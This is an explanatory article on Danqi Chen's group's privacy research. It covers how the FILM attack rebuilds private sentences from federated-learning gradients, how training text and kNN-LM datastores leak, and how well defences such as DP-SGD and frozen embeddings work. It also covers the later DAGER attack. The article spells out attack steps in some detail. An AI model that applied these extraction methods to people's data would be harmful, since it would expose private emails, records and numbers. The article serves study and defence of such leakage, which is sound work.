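# Danqi Chen's research on privacy leakage in federated and retrieval-based language models

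## What did Chen and her co-authors study, and by what routes can private text leak?

Danqi Chen is a computer scientist at Princeton University who works on language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers adapt these models to private text, such as hospital records, company email and what people type on their phones. In 2022 and 2023, Chen published two studies of how that text can leak, with the Princeton computer scientist Kai Li and several other co-authors.

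*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* introduced FILM, an attack that rebuilds sentences from the messages computers exchange while training a model together. The paper also proposed a defence, which leaves the model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) unchanged during training. It appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Samyak Gupta and Yangsibo Huang contributed equally to the paper and wrote it with Zexuan Zhong, Tianyu Gao, Li and Chen.

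A year later, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measured how much private text an outsider can extract from a model that looks things up in a store of private documents. Their paper, *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, was posted as a preprint in May 2023 and appeared that December at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in Singapore. Its authors are listed as Huang, Gupta, Zhong, Li and Chen, in that order. Chen is last on both papers, a position usually given to a senior author in computer science, and the findings belong to the whole group.

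According to Chen's homepage, Chen is an associate professor, co-leads the Princeton NLP Group and is an associate director of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a research initiative on large AI models. Chen spent the 2025–26 academic year on the technical staff of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Chen has also worked on retrieval outside the privacy research. Huang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Zhong, Tao Lei and Chen on training language models with added memory, and a 2023 tutorial on retrieval-based models that Chen co-authored.

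The group had tried to build a defence before it worked on an attack. *TextHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which Chen and Li co-wrote, proposed training on blends of several texts' numerical representations, with signs flipped at random. This reduced accuracy by an average of 1.9%. Xie and Hong (2021), in *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding*, then recovered 88 to 100% of the hidden texts in their tests, though they assumed that the attacker has the encoding model and can obtain the private dataset, but doesn't know which of its texts were used in training.

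### Updates in transit

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones. The text on a phone can improve typing suggestions and speech recognition, but it is often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre.

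In the version that Gupta and colleagues attack, one round runs like this:

1. A central server sends the current model parameters, θₜ, to each of N clients.
2. Client i draws a random batch Bᵢ of sentences from its private text and computes the gradient ∇L(θₜ; Bᵢ), the list of changes to the parameters that this batch calls for.
3. The client sends the gradient to the server and keeps the sentences.
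4. The server adds up the gradients and updates the model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · Σᵢ ∇L(θₜ; Bᵢ)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The next round starts from θₜ₊₁.

This is the simplest form of the scheme. Developers usually replace the plain update with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. McMahan and colleagues averaged whole models, which took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a gradient for every batch. The simple form is probably also the easiest to attack, because each message reflects only one batch.

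The attacker here is "honest but curious" and reads the traffic between the server and one client without tampering with it. Other researchers have studied a malicious server that alters the weights it sends out to make the text easier to recover. The honest-but-curious attacker sees the gradient and all the parameters, including the vocabulary and the embedding of every token, and can choose any round of training to inspect. Because the gradient is computed from the batch and the parameters, the text is the only unknown, and nothing in the protocol prevents the attacker from working backwards to it. FILM does this by first finding out which words occur in the batch.

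Gupta and colleagues count the attack as a success if it recovers a single sentence from a batch. They argue that recovering a sentence from every batch over a whole training run would expose a considerable fraction of the private data. That holds only if the attack recovers different sentences, not the same easy ones on each pass through the data. Encrypting the gradients would prevent an eavesdropper from reading them, but it often slows training and needs special setup.

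### The trained model

Text can also leak from a finished model, after gradients are no longer being sent. Training raises the probability the model gives to each next token of the training text, so a model that had memorised the text would get a perfect score.

For some years many researchers thought this was a small risk for large models. They associated leakage with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training text than on new text, and large models showed little of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can leak training text even when it overfits very little. They tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from public web pages. Its average loss on that text was only about 10% lower than on unseen text, yet it had memorised some passages word for word. There were too few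 of these passages to noticeably change the average.

Huang and colleagues adopt Carlini and colleagues' definition of a leak. A string s is *extractable* from a model if s is the model's most likely continuation of some prefix c. Carlini and colleagues also define s as *k-eidetically* memorised if it is extractable and occurs in at most k training documents. The number of documents distinguishes the spelling of a common word, which any usable model must have learned from thousands of pages, from a phone number that appeared on one page. The definition has a known flaw, since any string is extractable from a model that follows the prompt "Repeat the following sentence". Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by using only short prefixes.

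Their attack needs no access to the model's insides, only its outputs and the probabilities it assigns. It has two steps: generate a large number of texts from the model, then rank them by how likely each is to be memorised. The ranking relies on perplexity, which for a text of l tokens is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/l) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives every token of a text probability 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing each time among twenty equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Both Princeton papers measure a model's usefulness by its perplexity on text held back from training, where lower is better. But low perplexity on a specific string containing a password is a warning that the model may leak it.

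Low perplexity alone also picks out stock phrases, which any model can predict easily. The attacker therefore compares the target with a reference model that has not seen the private text, and ranks candidates by the ratio PPL(target) / PPL(reference), lowest first. In an invented example, a stock phrase might have perplexity 3 under both models, giving a ratio of 1. A line from a private email might have perplexity 5 under the target and 200 under the reference, giving a ratio of 0.025, so it would rank above the stock phrase.

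Carlini and colleagues combined three ways of generating text from GPT-2 with six ways of ranking it and took 100 candidates from each combination. With help from GPT-2's creators, they confirmed that more than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were verbatim training text. In the best combination, 67% were. One candidate contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Larger versions of GPT-2 leaked more than smaller ones.

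Those figures now look low. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extraction rates for openly released models that are orders of magnitude higher. The researchers extracted more than 30 million distinct 50-token training sequences from GPT-Neo 6B, a model with six billion parameters. They did so mostly by generating far more output, so a low extraction count may only mean that the attack stopped early.

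Memorisation also contributes to leakage in federated learning. An eavesdropper receives the partly trained model along with the gradients, and Gupta and colleagues use what the model has memorised to put the recovered words in order.

### The datastore

A retrieval-based model can contain private text that it was never trained on. Huang and colleagues study one design, the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. It combines an ordinary language model with a datastore, a long list of contexts, each stored with the word that came next.

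To build the datastore, the developer runs an encoder over a body of text. At each position the encoder turns the preceding words cᵢ into a vector, the *key*, and the developer files it together with the actual next word wᵢ. When a user sends a prompt x, an encoder turns the prompt into a vector as well, the *query*, and the system looks up the k keys closest to it. Each of these neighbours then votes for its own next word, with a weight that shrinks as its distance d from the query grows:

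p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ over neighbours with wᵢ = y of exp( −d(keyᵢ, query) / t )

The temperature t controls how sharply the closest neighbours dominate. The system finally mixes this vote with the language model's own prediction:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

An invented case shows what the mixing can do to a secret. Suppose a company's datastore contains its staff email, and an outsider types "You can reach Dana at". For simplicity, treat Dana's phone number as a single token. The language model alone gives it a probability of 0.001. The system finds three neighbours, with t = 1 and λ = 0.3:

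| Neighbour's next word | Distance d | Weight exp(−d) | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's number | 1 | 0.368 | 0.576 |
| Dana's number | 2 | 0.135 | 0.212 |
| "home" | 2 | 0.135 | 0.212 |

The number's share of the vote is 0.576 + 0.212 = 0.788, so its final probability is 0.3 × 0.788 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.24. The lookup makes the number more than two hundred times as likely, even though nobody trained the model on Dana's email. A real phone number takes several tokens, so the system repeats the lookup for each.

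A real system would use far more than three neighbours. Huang and colleagues tried values of k from 64 to 2,048 and of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and kept the pair that gave the lowest perplexity. If the invented system consulted 64 neighbours, and the 61 new ones were all at distance 2 and paired with other words, the number's probability would fall to about 0.018, which is still about eighteen times what the model alone would give.

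The attacker in this setting sees much less than the eavesdropper on federated training. Huang and colleagues consider a firm, such as a bank, that offers a kNN-LM to the public through a programming interface (API). The attacker can send prompts, read completions and compute perplexities, but cannot inspect the parameters or open the datastore. The study does not cover a person who privately runs such a model over their own mailbox, since no outsider can query it. It also excludes RETRO and Atlas, two retrieval-based models whose architectures differ enough that the results may not carry over.

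### Scoring a reconstruction and limiting a leak

Attacks on text rarely recover a perfect copy, so both papers use ROUGE-L to measure how close the recovered text is to the original. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and scales its length by the texts' lengths to give a score between 0 and 1. This measures shared wording, which is only loosely related to how much harm a leak does. For example, if the private text were "please call me at 555-0142 today", the reconstruction "please call me today at 555-0142" would share five of six words in order and score 0.83. The reconstruction "please call me at 555-0199 today" would also score 0.83, even though it doesn't reveal the real phone number.

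Each paper therefore adds a second measure. Gupta and colleagues report the share of names, places, dates and similar details that an attack recovers exactly, and Huang and colleagues count the phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses recovered intact. Success rates from the two papers are not comparable, because the papers also set different thresholds for a successful reconstruction. Huang and colleagues require a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, while Gupta and colleagues, when they try to recover many sentences from one batch, describe scores of 0.25 or higher as strong leakage.

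On the side of defence, both papers test differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system puts out. A randomised procedure A satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one individual's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding a person's data can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, a value that appears in both papers, the limit is about 22,000 times. At that level the formula guarantees very little, though the protection may still hinder an attack in practice.

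The usual way to train a neural network under this limit is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). It computes a separate gradient for each training example and scales down any whose length exceeds a bound C, so that no single example can change the model much. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model worse at predicting text.

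### The models and texts

Both studies use GPT-2 base, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, which has 117 million parameters by Gupta and colleagues' count. The main GPT-2 model in Carlini and colleagues' extraction work was more than ten times larger. Since larger models memorise more, the Princeton experiments probably understate what a bigger model would retain.

Huang and colleagues mainly used the Enron collection as a stand-in for private text. It contains around 500,000 emails by employees of the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails are public, but they include real names, addresses and passwords. In the part they used for training, they found 1,621 different phone numbers, 758 email addresses and 1,396 web addresses. They repeated some of their tests on 5,000 medical transcriptions.

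The other shared dataset, WikiText-103, consists of Wikipedia articles. Gupta and colleagues treat it as private text to attack, alongside Enron. Both datasets can serve as targets because GPT-2's training data contained no Wikipedia pages and very probably no Enron emails, so the original model should not have memorised the sentences already. Huang and colleagues instead use WikiText-103 as the harmless public text that a developer might put in the datastore in place of the emails.

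Gupta and colleagues attacked only the sentences in these collections that have fewer than 40 tokens, mention at least one named person, place, organisation, product or event, and have a perplexity below 50 under the original GPT-2. That left 203,456 sentences from WikiText-103 and 31,797 from Enron. The perplexity filter favours the attack, because FILM uses the language model to guess word order, and the filter removes the sentences that the model predicts least well.

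## How does the FILM attack rebuild sentences from gradients, and how much does it recover?

FILM has three steps. The attacker identifies from the gradient which words occur in the batch, uses the language model to string some of them into a sentence, and then rearranges the result to improve it. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of two short sentences, of which one is "The cat chases the mouse." and the other, judging by its words, is "Let sleeping dogs lie."

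### The bag of words

GPT-2 keeps its word embeddings in a matrix, with one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. When the model reads a sentence, it looks up only the rows for the tokens in that sentence. On this input side, the gradient for token v is

G_in(v) = Σ over positions t where xₜ = v of ∂L/∂eₜ

where eₜ is the embedding looked up at position t. If v never occurs in the batch, the sum is empty and the row is exactly zero.

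The idea of exploiting this comes from Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. They wanted to infer facts about the training data, not to rebuild sentences. In one experiment on Yelp health-care reviews, they inferred the reviewed doctor's specialty with perfect accuracy.

In the example, the non-zero rows give ten tokens: "Let", "The", "cat", "chases", "dogs", "lie", "mouse", "sleeping", "the" and the full stop. This list, called the bag of words, doesn't show which words belong together or how often each one occurs. GPT-2 also has an embedding for each position in a text, and the non-zero rows in the gradient of those embeddings give the length of the longest sentence in the batch.

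When a batch is small, the bag of words alone can reveal private information. If the batch is a single sentence, an eavesdropper who finds a surname and the name of a disease in it can probably guess who has the disease without knowing the word order.

### One matrix, two uses

There is a complication, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix again at the output. To predict the next token, it compares its internal vector hₜ with every row of the matrix and turns the results into probabilities. This adds a second part to each row's gradient:

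G_out(v) = Σₜ ( pₜ(v) − yₜ(v) ) · hₜ

Here pₜ(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token, and yₜ(v) is 1 if v comes next and 0 otherwise. Since the model gives every token at least a tiny probability, every row receives some gradient. *AF-Muon* (2026), a paper on training methods for models with a shared matrix, proves that the input part is sparse and the output part is generally dense. The non-zero rule, taken literally, would therefore return almost the whole vocabulary.

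Row length still helps the attacker. Suppose the text so far is "The cat chases the", the next word is "mouse", and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "mouse", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.00001 to "parliament". The row for "mouse" receives −0.8 · hₜ, which is 80,000 times as long as the contribution to "parliament" but only eight times as long as the contribution to "dog", a plausible word that isn't in the batch. A cut-off on row length should therefore identify the words in the batch well, with some mistakes.

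Fowl, Geiping and colleagues found roughly this in *Decepticons* (2022). All the rows of GPT-2's embedding gradient were non-zero in their test, but the user's tokens were clearly distinguishable from the rest in an update covering 13,824 tokens. Their cut-off, at 1.5 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, reached 93.1% accuracy for GPT-2. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues cite FILM's rule only for models with separate input and output matrices. When the matrices are shared, they take the rows with the largest gradients and solve a least-squares problem to discard tokens that never appeared as inputs. They expect this to recover most of the real tokens along with some false ones.

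With no defence in place, Gupta and colleagues at Princeton report a precision and a recall of 1.00 for the recovered tokens at a batch size of 16. Sixteen sentences of fewer than 40 tokens contain at most 624 different tokens, so returning the whole vocabulary would have given a precision of little more than 1%. They must have separated the two parts of the gradient, used separate matrices or applied some cut-off, but they don't explain which. In their conference slides, they repeat the non-zero rule without mentioning the shared matrix. The instructions published with their code start from a prepared data file and cover only the later steps.

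Work by Fowl and colleagues suggests that the attack would still work despite this complication. But if the experiments used a perfect bag of words, the results below are somewhat better than an eavesdropper could expect with an ordinary GPT-2.

### From words to a sentence

Even if each of the ten tokens is used exactly once, there are 3,628,800 ways to order them, and a real batch has far more tokens. FILM narrows the choice with beam search, which builds several candidate texts at once, word by word, and drops the weak ones along the way:

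1. Choose words that could open a sentence, for example those with a capital letter. Here they are "Let" and "The".
2. Extend each candidate with words from the bag, and score every extension by log P(text) − ρ · R(text). P is the probability under the current model, R counts repeated word sequences, and ρ sets the penalty for them.
3. Keep the k best candidates and extend them again, up to 40 words.
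4. Output the text with the highest overall probability.

Beam search tends to repeat words, and the bag of words recovered from the gradients doesn't show how many times each one occurs. FILM therefore penalises repeated pairs of words, which worked about as well as giving the attacker the word counts. A beam of around 32 candidates gave the best balance between quality and computing time.

In the example, the search produces "The mouse chases the cat." The words are right and the sentence is fluent, but the animals have changed places. FILM then tries to repair the order, using a score in which lower is better:

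S(x) = PPL(x) + β · ‖∇L(x)‖

The first term is the candidate's perplexity. The second is the length of the gradient that the candidate would produce if the model trained on it, multiplied by a weight β that worked best at 1. This gradient should be short for a sentence the model has already trained on, because the model has little left to learn from it. Gupta and colleagues checked this on five training sentences, comparing each with 30 versions in which they had swapped, deleted or inserted a token. The originals usually had both lower perplexity and shorter gradients. The sample is small, but the pattern is as expected.

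For 200 rounds, FILM cuts the sentence into phrases and rearranges them. For another 200, it swaps two tokens, deletes one or inserts one from the bag, and keeps the best-scoring version each time. The example sentence ends up as "The cat chases the mouse." Recovering one sentence took less than a minute on a consumer graphics card.

Neither score compares a candidate with the gradient the attacker intercepted, since the gradient in the second formula is the candidate's own. After the first step, FILM uses only the bag of words and the maximum length from the client's message, so a fluent sentence made of the right words can score well even if no one wrote it.

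### Averages and best cases

For the main results, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each dataset and attacked 20 batches of each size. The table gives the mean ROUGE-L score, with the best of the 20 in brackets, and the average share of named entities recovered exactly.

| Batch size | ROUGE-L, WikiText-103 | ROUGE-L, Enron | Entities, WikiText-103 | Entities, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
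| 1 | 0.54 (1.00) | 0.61 (1.00) | 28% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.27 (0.47) | 0.31 (0.81) | 26% | 40% |
| 64 | 0.26 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.74) | 36% | 35% |
| 128 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.29 (0.72) | 28% | 38% |

At batch size 1, FILM recovered on average about half of a Wikipedia sentence by this measure, and little more than a quarter of its named entities. In the main text, Gupta and colleagues describe all their scores at this batch size as "close to 1" and the recovery as near-perfect, which fits only the best cases.

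The scores fall sharply as the batch grows from 1 to 16 sentences and then hardly change. Part of this apparent robustness to large batches may be chance, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a sentence that happens to share wording with a fluent guess. Gupta and colleagues also ran the beam search without the bag of words and found that the bag gave a clear advantage mainly in small batches, though it helped recover more named entities in larger ones. Shrikanth and colleagues go further and count FILM among the older attacks that fail to recover text meaningfully as batches grow.

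A reconstruction can score highly and still get details wrong. On the Enron emails, the best reconstructions at batch sizes of 16 and 128 were versions of the same sentence, about Enron ousting its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, during an inquiry into his partnerships. One version put the cost to the company at $35 million and the other at more than $1 billion, so at least one is wrong. The sentence also reads like a news report. If employees forwarded it to each other, it may appear many times in the training data, which would make it easier to recover than a private remark.

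### Comparison with gradient matching

Earlier attacks on text used gradient matching, a method borrowed from work on images. The attacker starts with random vectors in place of the private text, computes the gradient they would produce, and repeatedly adjusts them to bring that gradient closer to the intercepted one. Finally, the attacker replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

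The first such attack was Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), which Ligeng Zhu and colleagues published in 2019. DLG uses Euclidean distance to compare the gradients of its guessed text with the real ones, so a few large gradient entries dominate the search. *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added a second distance that gives small differences more weight and emphasizes the layers nearest the input. On BERT and similar models, TAG recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens in a dataset of sentences typically 5 to 15 words long.

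Gupta and colleagues ran both against GPT-2. These are their averages on WikiText-103, with ROUGE-L first and the share of named entities second:

| Batch size | DLG | TAG | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 / 3% | 0.33 / 43% | 0.54 / 25% |
| 4 | 0.05 / 4% | 0.11 / 18% | 0.37 / 26% |
| 16 | 0.06 / 5% | 0.07 / 15% | 0.27 / 25% |
| 32 | 0.04 / 5% | 0.08 / 13% | 0.26 / 24% |

DLG produced gibberish unless it started from a text that differed from the original by only one or two words. TAG did much better on a single sentence, but its performance fell sharply when there were more. FILM had a higher ROUGE-L score at every batch size, by a wide margin for batches of four or more sentences.

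In these tests, TAG was better than FILM at recovering named entities from a single sentence. At batch size 1, it recovered 43% of them on WikiText-103, against FILM's 25%, and 45% on Enron, against 35%. These results are an exception to Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that FILM recovers more than the earlier methods at every batch size and on both datasets. TAG probably did better because it fits its tokens to the actual gradient without regard to fluency. One of its reconstructions, "Both recorded teams seven but Michigan to recorded penalties 40 more penalty outstanding", has the words badly out of order but correctly includes "Michigan".

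FILM's Enron results also differ between this comparison and the paper's main results. Its average ROUGE-L on single sentences is 0.70 in this comparison and 0.61 in the main results. For named entities in batches of 16, the figures are 69% and 40%. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the differences, so small gaps between methods on Enron deserve little weight.

LAMP, another attack from 2022, combines gradient matching with a language model that helps it favour natural-sounding text. Gupta and colleagues say it works on batches of up to four sentences in classification tasks with BERT, but they didn't test it themselves, so they showed FILM outperforming only DLG and TAG.

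### Why further training helps the attacker

FILM recovered sentences more accurately after the model had trained on the private text. Gupta and colleagues attacked single WikiText-103 sentences at different points in training. The average ROUGE-L was 0.41 with the original GPT-2, before any of this training, and later rose to 0.53. In work on images, by contrast, well-trained models were harder to attack because gradients shrink as training goes on.

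In one example, the original sentence said that the short-tail stingray forages for food both at night and during the day. Before training, FILM produced a jumble that repeated "night" and "day". After 20,000 training steps it recovered most of the sentence, and after 40,000 it recovered every word in the right order. Reconstructions were worse when the model started from random weights, though the gap narrowed as training continued.

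Gupta and colleagues attribute the improvement to memorisation. Training on a sentence makes its true word order more probable, and both the beam search and the reordering favour more probable sequences. These runs trained for 90,000 steps of 16 sentences each on a set of 200,000 sentences, or about seven passes through the data. A client's sentence that the model is seeing for the first time is closer to the untrained case, where the score was 0.41.

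Memorisation may not fully explain the recovery, because training on Wikipedia also teaches the model how its articles are written, which would help the attack recover sentences the model had never seen. Attacking sentences held back from training would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test. Recovery was about the same with 5,000 training sentences as with 200,000, although models usually memorise small datasets more readily. Early stopping may explain this, since it ends training before the model has seen a small dataset many times.

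### Several sentences from one batch

The attacker extracts more than one sentence from a batch by repeating the beam search with a penalty for word sequences that earlier runs produced. Gupta and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103 batches of 16 and counted a sentence as recovered if a reconstruction scored above 0.25 on ROUGE-L.

| Repetitions | Share of the batch recovered | Share of outputs that are good |
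|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 19% | 28% |
| 20 | 25% | 21% |
| 50 | 30% | 12% |
| 100 | 34% | 7% |

After 100 repetitions, the attacker has recovered about five of the 16 sentences, mixed in with more than 90 failed attempts. Gupta and colleagues leave open how an attacker would identify the successful ones. Fluency wouldn't distinguish them, because the method aims to make every output fluent.

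The threshold is also generous. One of the paper's example sentences is about a man who died in a plane crash on 29 March 1959 on the way to Bangui. The reconstruction includes the plane crash, but gives the destination as Guadalcanal and a date in April 2015. An eavesdropper would learn that somebody wrote about a fatal crash, but would have the wrong place and date.

### Secrets the model cannot guess

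Gupta and colleagues attacked only short sentences with fairly low perplexity under GPT-2, meaning the model could predict their words fairly well. Random passwords and card numbers are hard to predict, so this filter probably removed many of the sentences whose exposure would do the most harm. Another filter kept only sentences with a named entity. These contained details worth stealing, but mostly ones that a language model can partly predict from context.

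The experiments also simulated federated learning with a single client. Gupta and colleagues argue that several clients with b sentences each are equivalent to one client with a proportionally larger batch, provided all their texts come from the same distribution. Real users' texts differ, and one person's messages repeat the same names and topics. That repetition could make a batch easier to reconstruct, because the bag of words is smaller, or harder, because its sentences are so alike.

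Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) later tested FILM on the kind of secret that the original filters tended to exclude. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, they ran it on GPT-2 with 200 planted sentences, each containing an item such as a card number, phone number or email address. FILM produced fluent sentences that resembled the training data, but none contained the planted secrets. Some contained a false one, such as a valid-looking phone number that appeared in none of the planted sentences. In the same study, the attack by Fowl and colleagues, which needs a malicious server, recovered 137 of the 200.

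Rashid and colleagues suspect that the false numbers came from GPT-2's earlier training, and they point out that the beam search favours likely words over sensitive ones. The search could also have combined parts of different real numbers, because GPT-2 splits a long number into short groups of digits and FILM can use only tokens from the bag. If the false numbers did contain digits from outside the batch, the bag must have included tokens that didn't belong there, which can happen with a shared matrix. Rashid and colleagues describe the test briefly, give no batch size, and were promoting a rival attack, so someone else needs to confirm that FILM failed completely.

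It doesn't contradict the original results, however. Gupta and colleagues found that FILM recovered between 26% and 40% of named entities on average, and all of them in some batches. A model can often predict names, places and dates from the surrounding words, especially once it has trained on the sentence, but nothing in the sentence helps it predict the digits of a card number.

Invented details also don't lower the entity score, which measures the share of original entities recovered. In one WikiText-103 reconstruction, FILM correctly recovered the name of a swimmer, Kristina Lennox-Silva, along with Puerto Rico and the 400 metres freestyle, but added that she had competed at a 2015 wrestling championship. An eavesdropper without the original couldn't tell which part was true.

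## Does freezing the word embeddings keep federated text private?

FILM starts from the bag of words, so a defence that hides which words a batch contains should stop it. Gupta and colleagues tested three defences: deleting small gradient entries, adding noise with DP-SGD, and freezing the word embeddings. They trained GPT-2 on WikiText-103 in batches of 16 sentences and measured what share of a batch's tokens the attacker could still identify. These are the results for the first two:

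| Defence | Perplexity | Tokens identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.46 | 100% |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 11.57 | 100% |
| Pruning 99% | 12.77 | 100% |
| Pruning 99.9% | 15.34 | 98% |
| Pruning 99.99% | 19.21 | 90% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 15 | 11.98 | 49% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 12.86 | 17% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 14.32 | 1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 16.31 | 0% |

### Pruning and noise

Gradient pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero before the client sends it. At the most extreme setting, only about 12,000 of GPT-2's 117 million entries remain, yet the attacker still identifies 90% of the tokens, because a single nonzero entry in a token's row of the embedding gradient is enough to identify it. Pruning may even help the attacker. When GPT-2 shares one matrix between input and output, the rows for tokens absent from the text contain mostly tiny values, which pruning removes first.

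DP-SGD hides far more text than pruning does for a similar increase in perplexity. At ε = 10 it raises perplexity about as much as pruning 99% of the entries, but it hides 83% of the tokens, while pruning hides none. The paper's abstract reports "a significant drop in utility" for both. That is fair for pruning, which raises perplexity by 68% before it hides even a tenth of the tokens. For DP-SGD, the size of the drop depends on ε. Perplexity rises by 42% at ε = 1, but by 12% at ε = 10 and under 5% at ε = 15, and many developers would accept a 12% increase to protect hospital records.

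The 17% that remain at ε = 10 could still matter. The tokens with the largest gradients stand out from the noise, and a token's gradient tends to be larger when the model gave it a low probability. Unusual names may therefore be easier to find than the average token.

Noise makes every row non-zero, so the attacker needs a cut-off. Gupta and colleagues use

τ = σ √(2 log d)

where σ is the scale of the noise and d is the width of a row. The formula approximates the largest value to expect among d draws of pure noise. For GPT-2, d is 768 and τ is about 3.6σ, so a token counts as present if any number in its row exceeds 3.6σ in size.

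The published results don't fit this rule. A row of 768 pure-noise values has about a 19% chance of containing at least one that large, so the attacker would wrongly flag some 9,000 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Even a real token whose signal was hidden by noise would be flagged nearly one time in five. Yet in the paper, 88% of the flagged tokens were correct at ε = 10, and the attacker found no real tokens at ε = 1. The experiment probably used a stricter cut-off, perhaps because σ stood for the noise setting before scaling. If so, a better-tuned attack might find more than 17% of the tokens.

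### The price of freezing

In the third defence, the client leaves the word embeddings at their initial values and sends no gradient for them. The effect on perplexity depends on where training starts:

| Starting point | Dataset | Embeddings trained | Embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | WikiText-103 | 11.40 | 11.48 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Enron | 7.09 | 7.30 |
| Random weights | WikiText-103 | 27.31 | 118.69 |
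| Random weights | Enron | 15.16 | 69.17 |

When training starts from a pretrained model, freezing the word embeddings raises perplexity by 0.7% on WikiText-103 and 3% on Enron. The WikiText-103 increase is 0.08, hardly larger than the gap between the two figures the paper gives for the undefended model, 11.40 and 11.46. When training starts from random weights, freezing more than quadruples perplexity, because the embeddings stay random. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend freezing only for developers who start from a public model. Both datasets are ordinary English, for which GPT-2 already has good embeddings, so perplexity might rise more on text full of drug codes or part numbers.

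The paper reports that the attacker recovers no tokens when the word embeddings are frozen, because FILM reads the words from the embedding gradient, which the client no longer sends. Gupta and colleagues concluded that recovering the bag of words was "no longer possible", but they didn't try an attack adapted to the defence. Their conclusion would be true only if words left no trace in the gradients of the other layers.

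### Finding the words in the attention layer

Federated text can still leak when the word embeddings are frozen. *DAGER* (2024), an attack by Ivo Petrov and colleagues, recovers whole batches of text without using the embedding gradient. It uses the first attention layer, where each token's vector first mixes with those of other tokens.

Suppose a batch contains b tokens in total and the model's vectors have d numbers each. Stack the input vectors of all the tokens into a matrix Z with b rows. The layer multiplies Z by a weight matrix W to get Q = ZW, and the gradient for W is

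∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's input vectors. If b is smaller than d, the columns normally span the same subspace as those input vectors, and the vector of a token that isn't in the batch almost never lies in that subspace.

In an invented example with d = 3, two tokens in the batch have the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the attacker sees two gradient columns, (2, −1, 3) and (1, 1, 3). Both columns and both token vectors lie in the plane where the third number equals twice the first plus the second. A token with the vector (1, 1, 0) does not, so the attacker rules it out. If the batch held three tokens with independent vectors, the columns would span all of three-dimensional space, and the attacker could not rule out any token.

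The attack on GPT-2 then runs in two stages:

1. For each token in the vocabulary and each position in a sentence, compute the input vector and measure its distance from the subspace. Keep the tokens whose distance is close to zero.
2. Build sentences from left to right. Extend each partial sentence with every token kept for the next position, run it through the first block of the model, and check the result against the gradient of the second attention layer.

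The second stage works because GPT-2 computes each position only from the text up to that point, so a correct beginning passes the check whatever follows. Unlike FILM, the attack compares its guesses with the client's actual gradient. It doesn't need the text to be fluent or the model to have memorised it.

Freezing the embeddings does not weaken this attack, and arguably makes its first stage more reliable, because the input vectors never change. A developer could also freeze the first attention layer, but the same equation holds in every layer, so the attacker could probably start from the next one, though this would take more computation.

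### How large a batch can be

The main limit is the number of tokens, which must fit within the model's width. GPT-2 base has a width of 768, so 16 sentences of 30 tokens each (480 tokens) fit, but 128 such sentences (3,840 tokens) do not. The larger batch would just fit in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096.

Petrov and colleagues claim to handle batches of up to 128, and their results closely match this limit. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

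| Texts | GPT-2, batch of 16 | GPT-2, 64 | GPT-2, 128 | LLaMA-2 7B, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 4–9 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 99.5 |
| SST-2, 4–13 words | 100.0 | 92.9 | 13.7 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 10–27 words | 100.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

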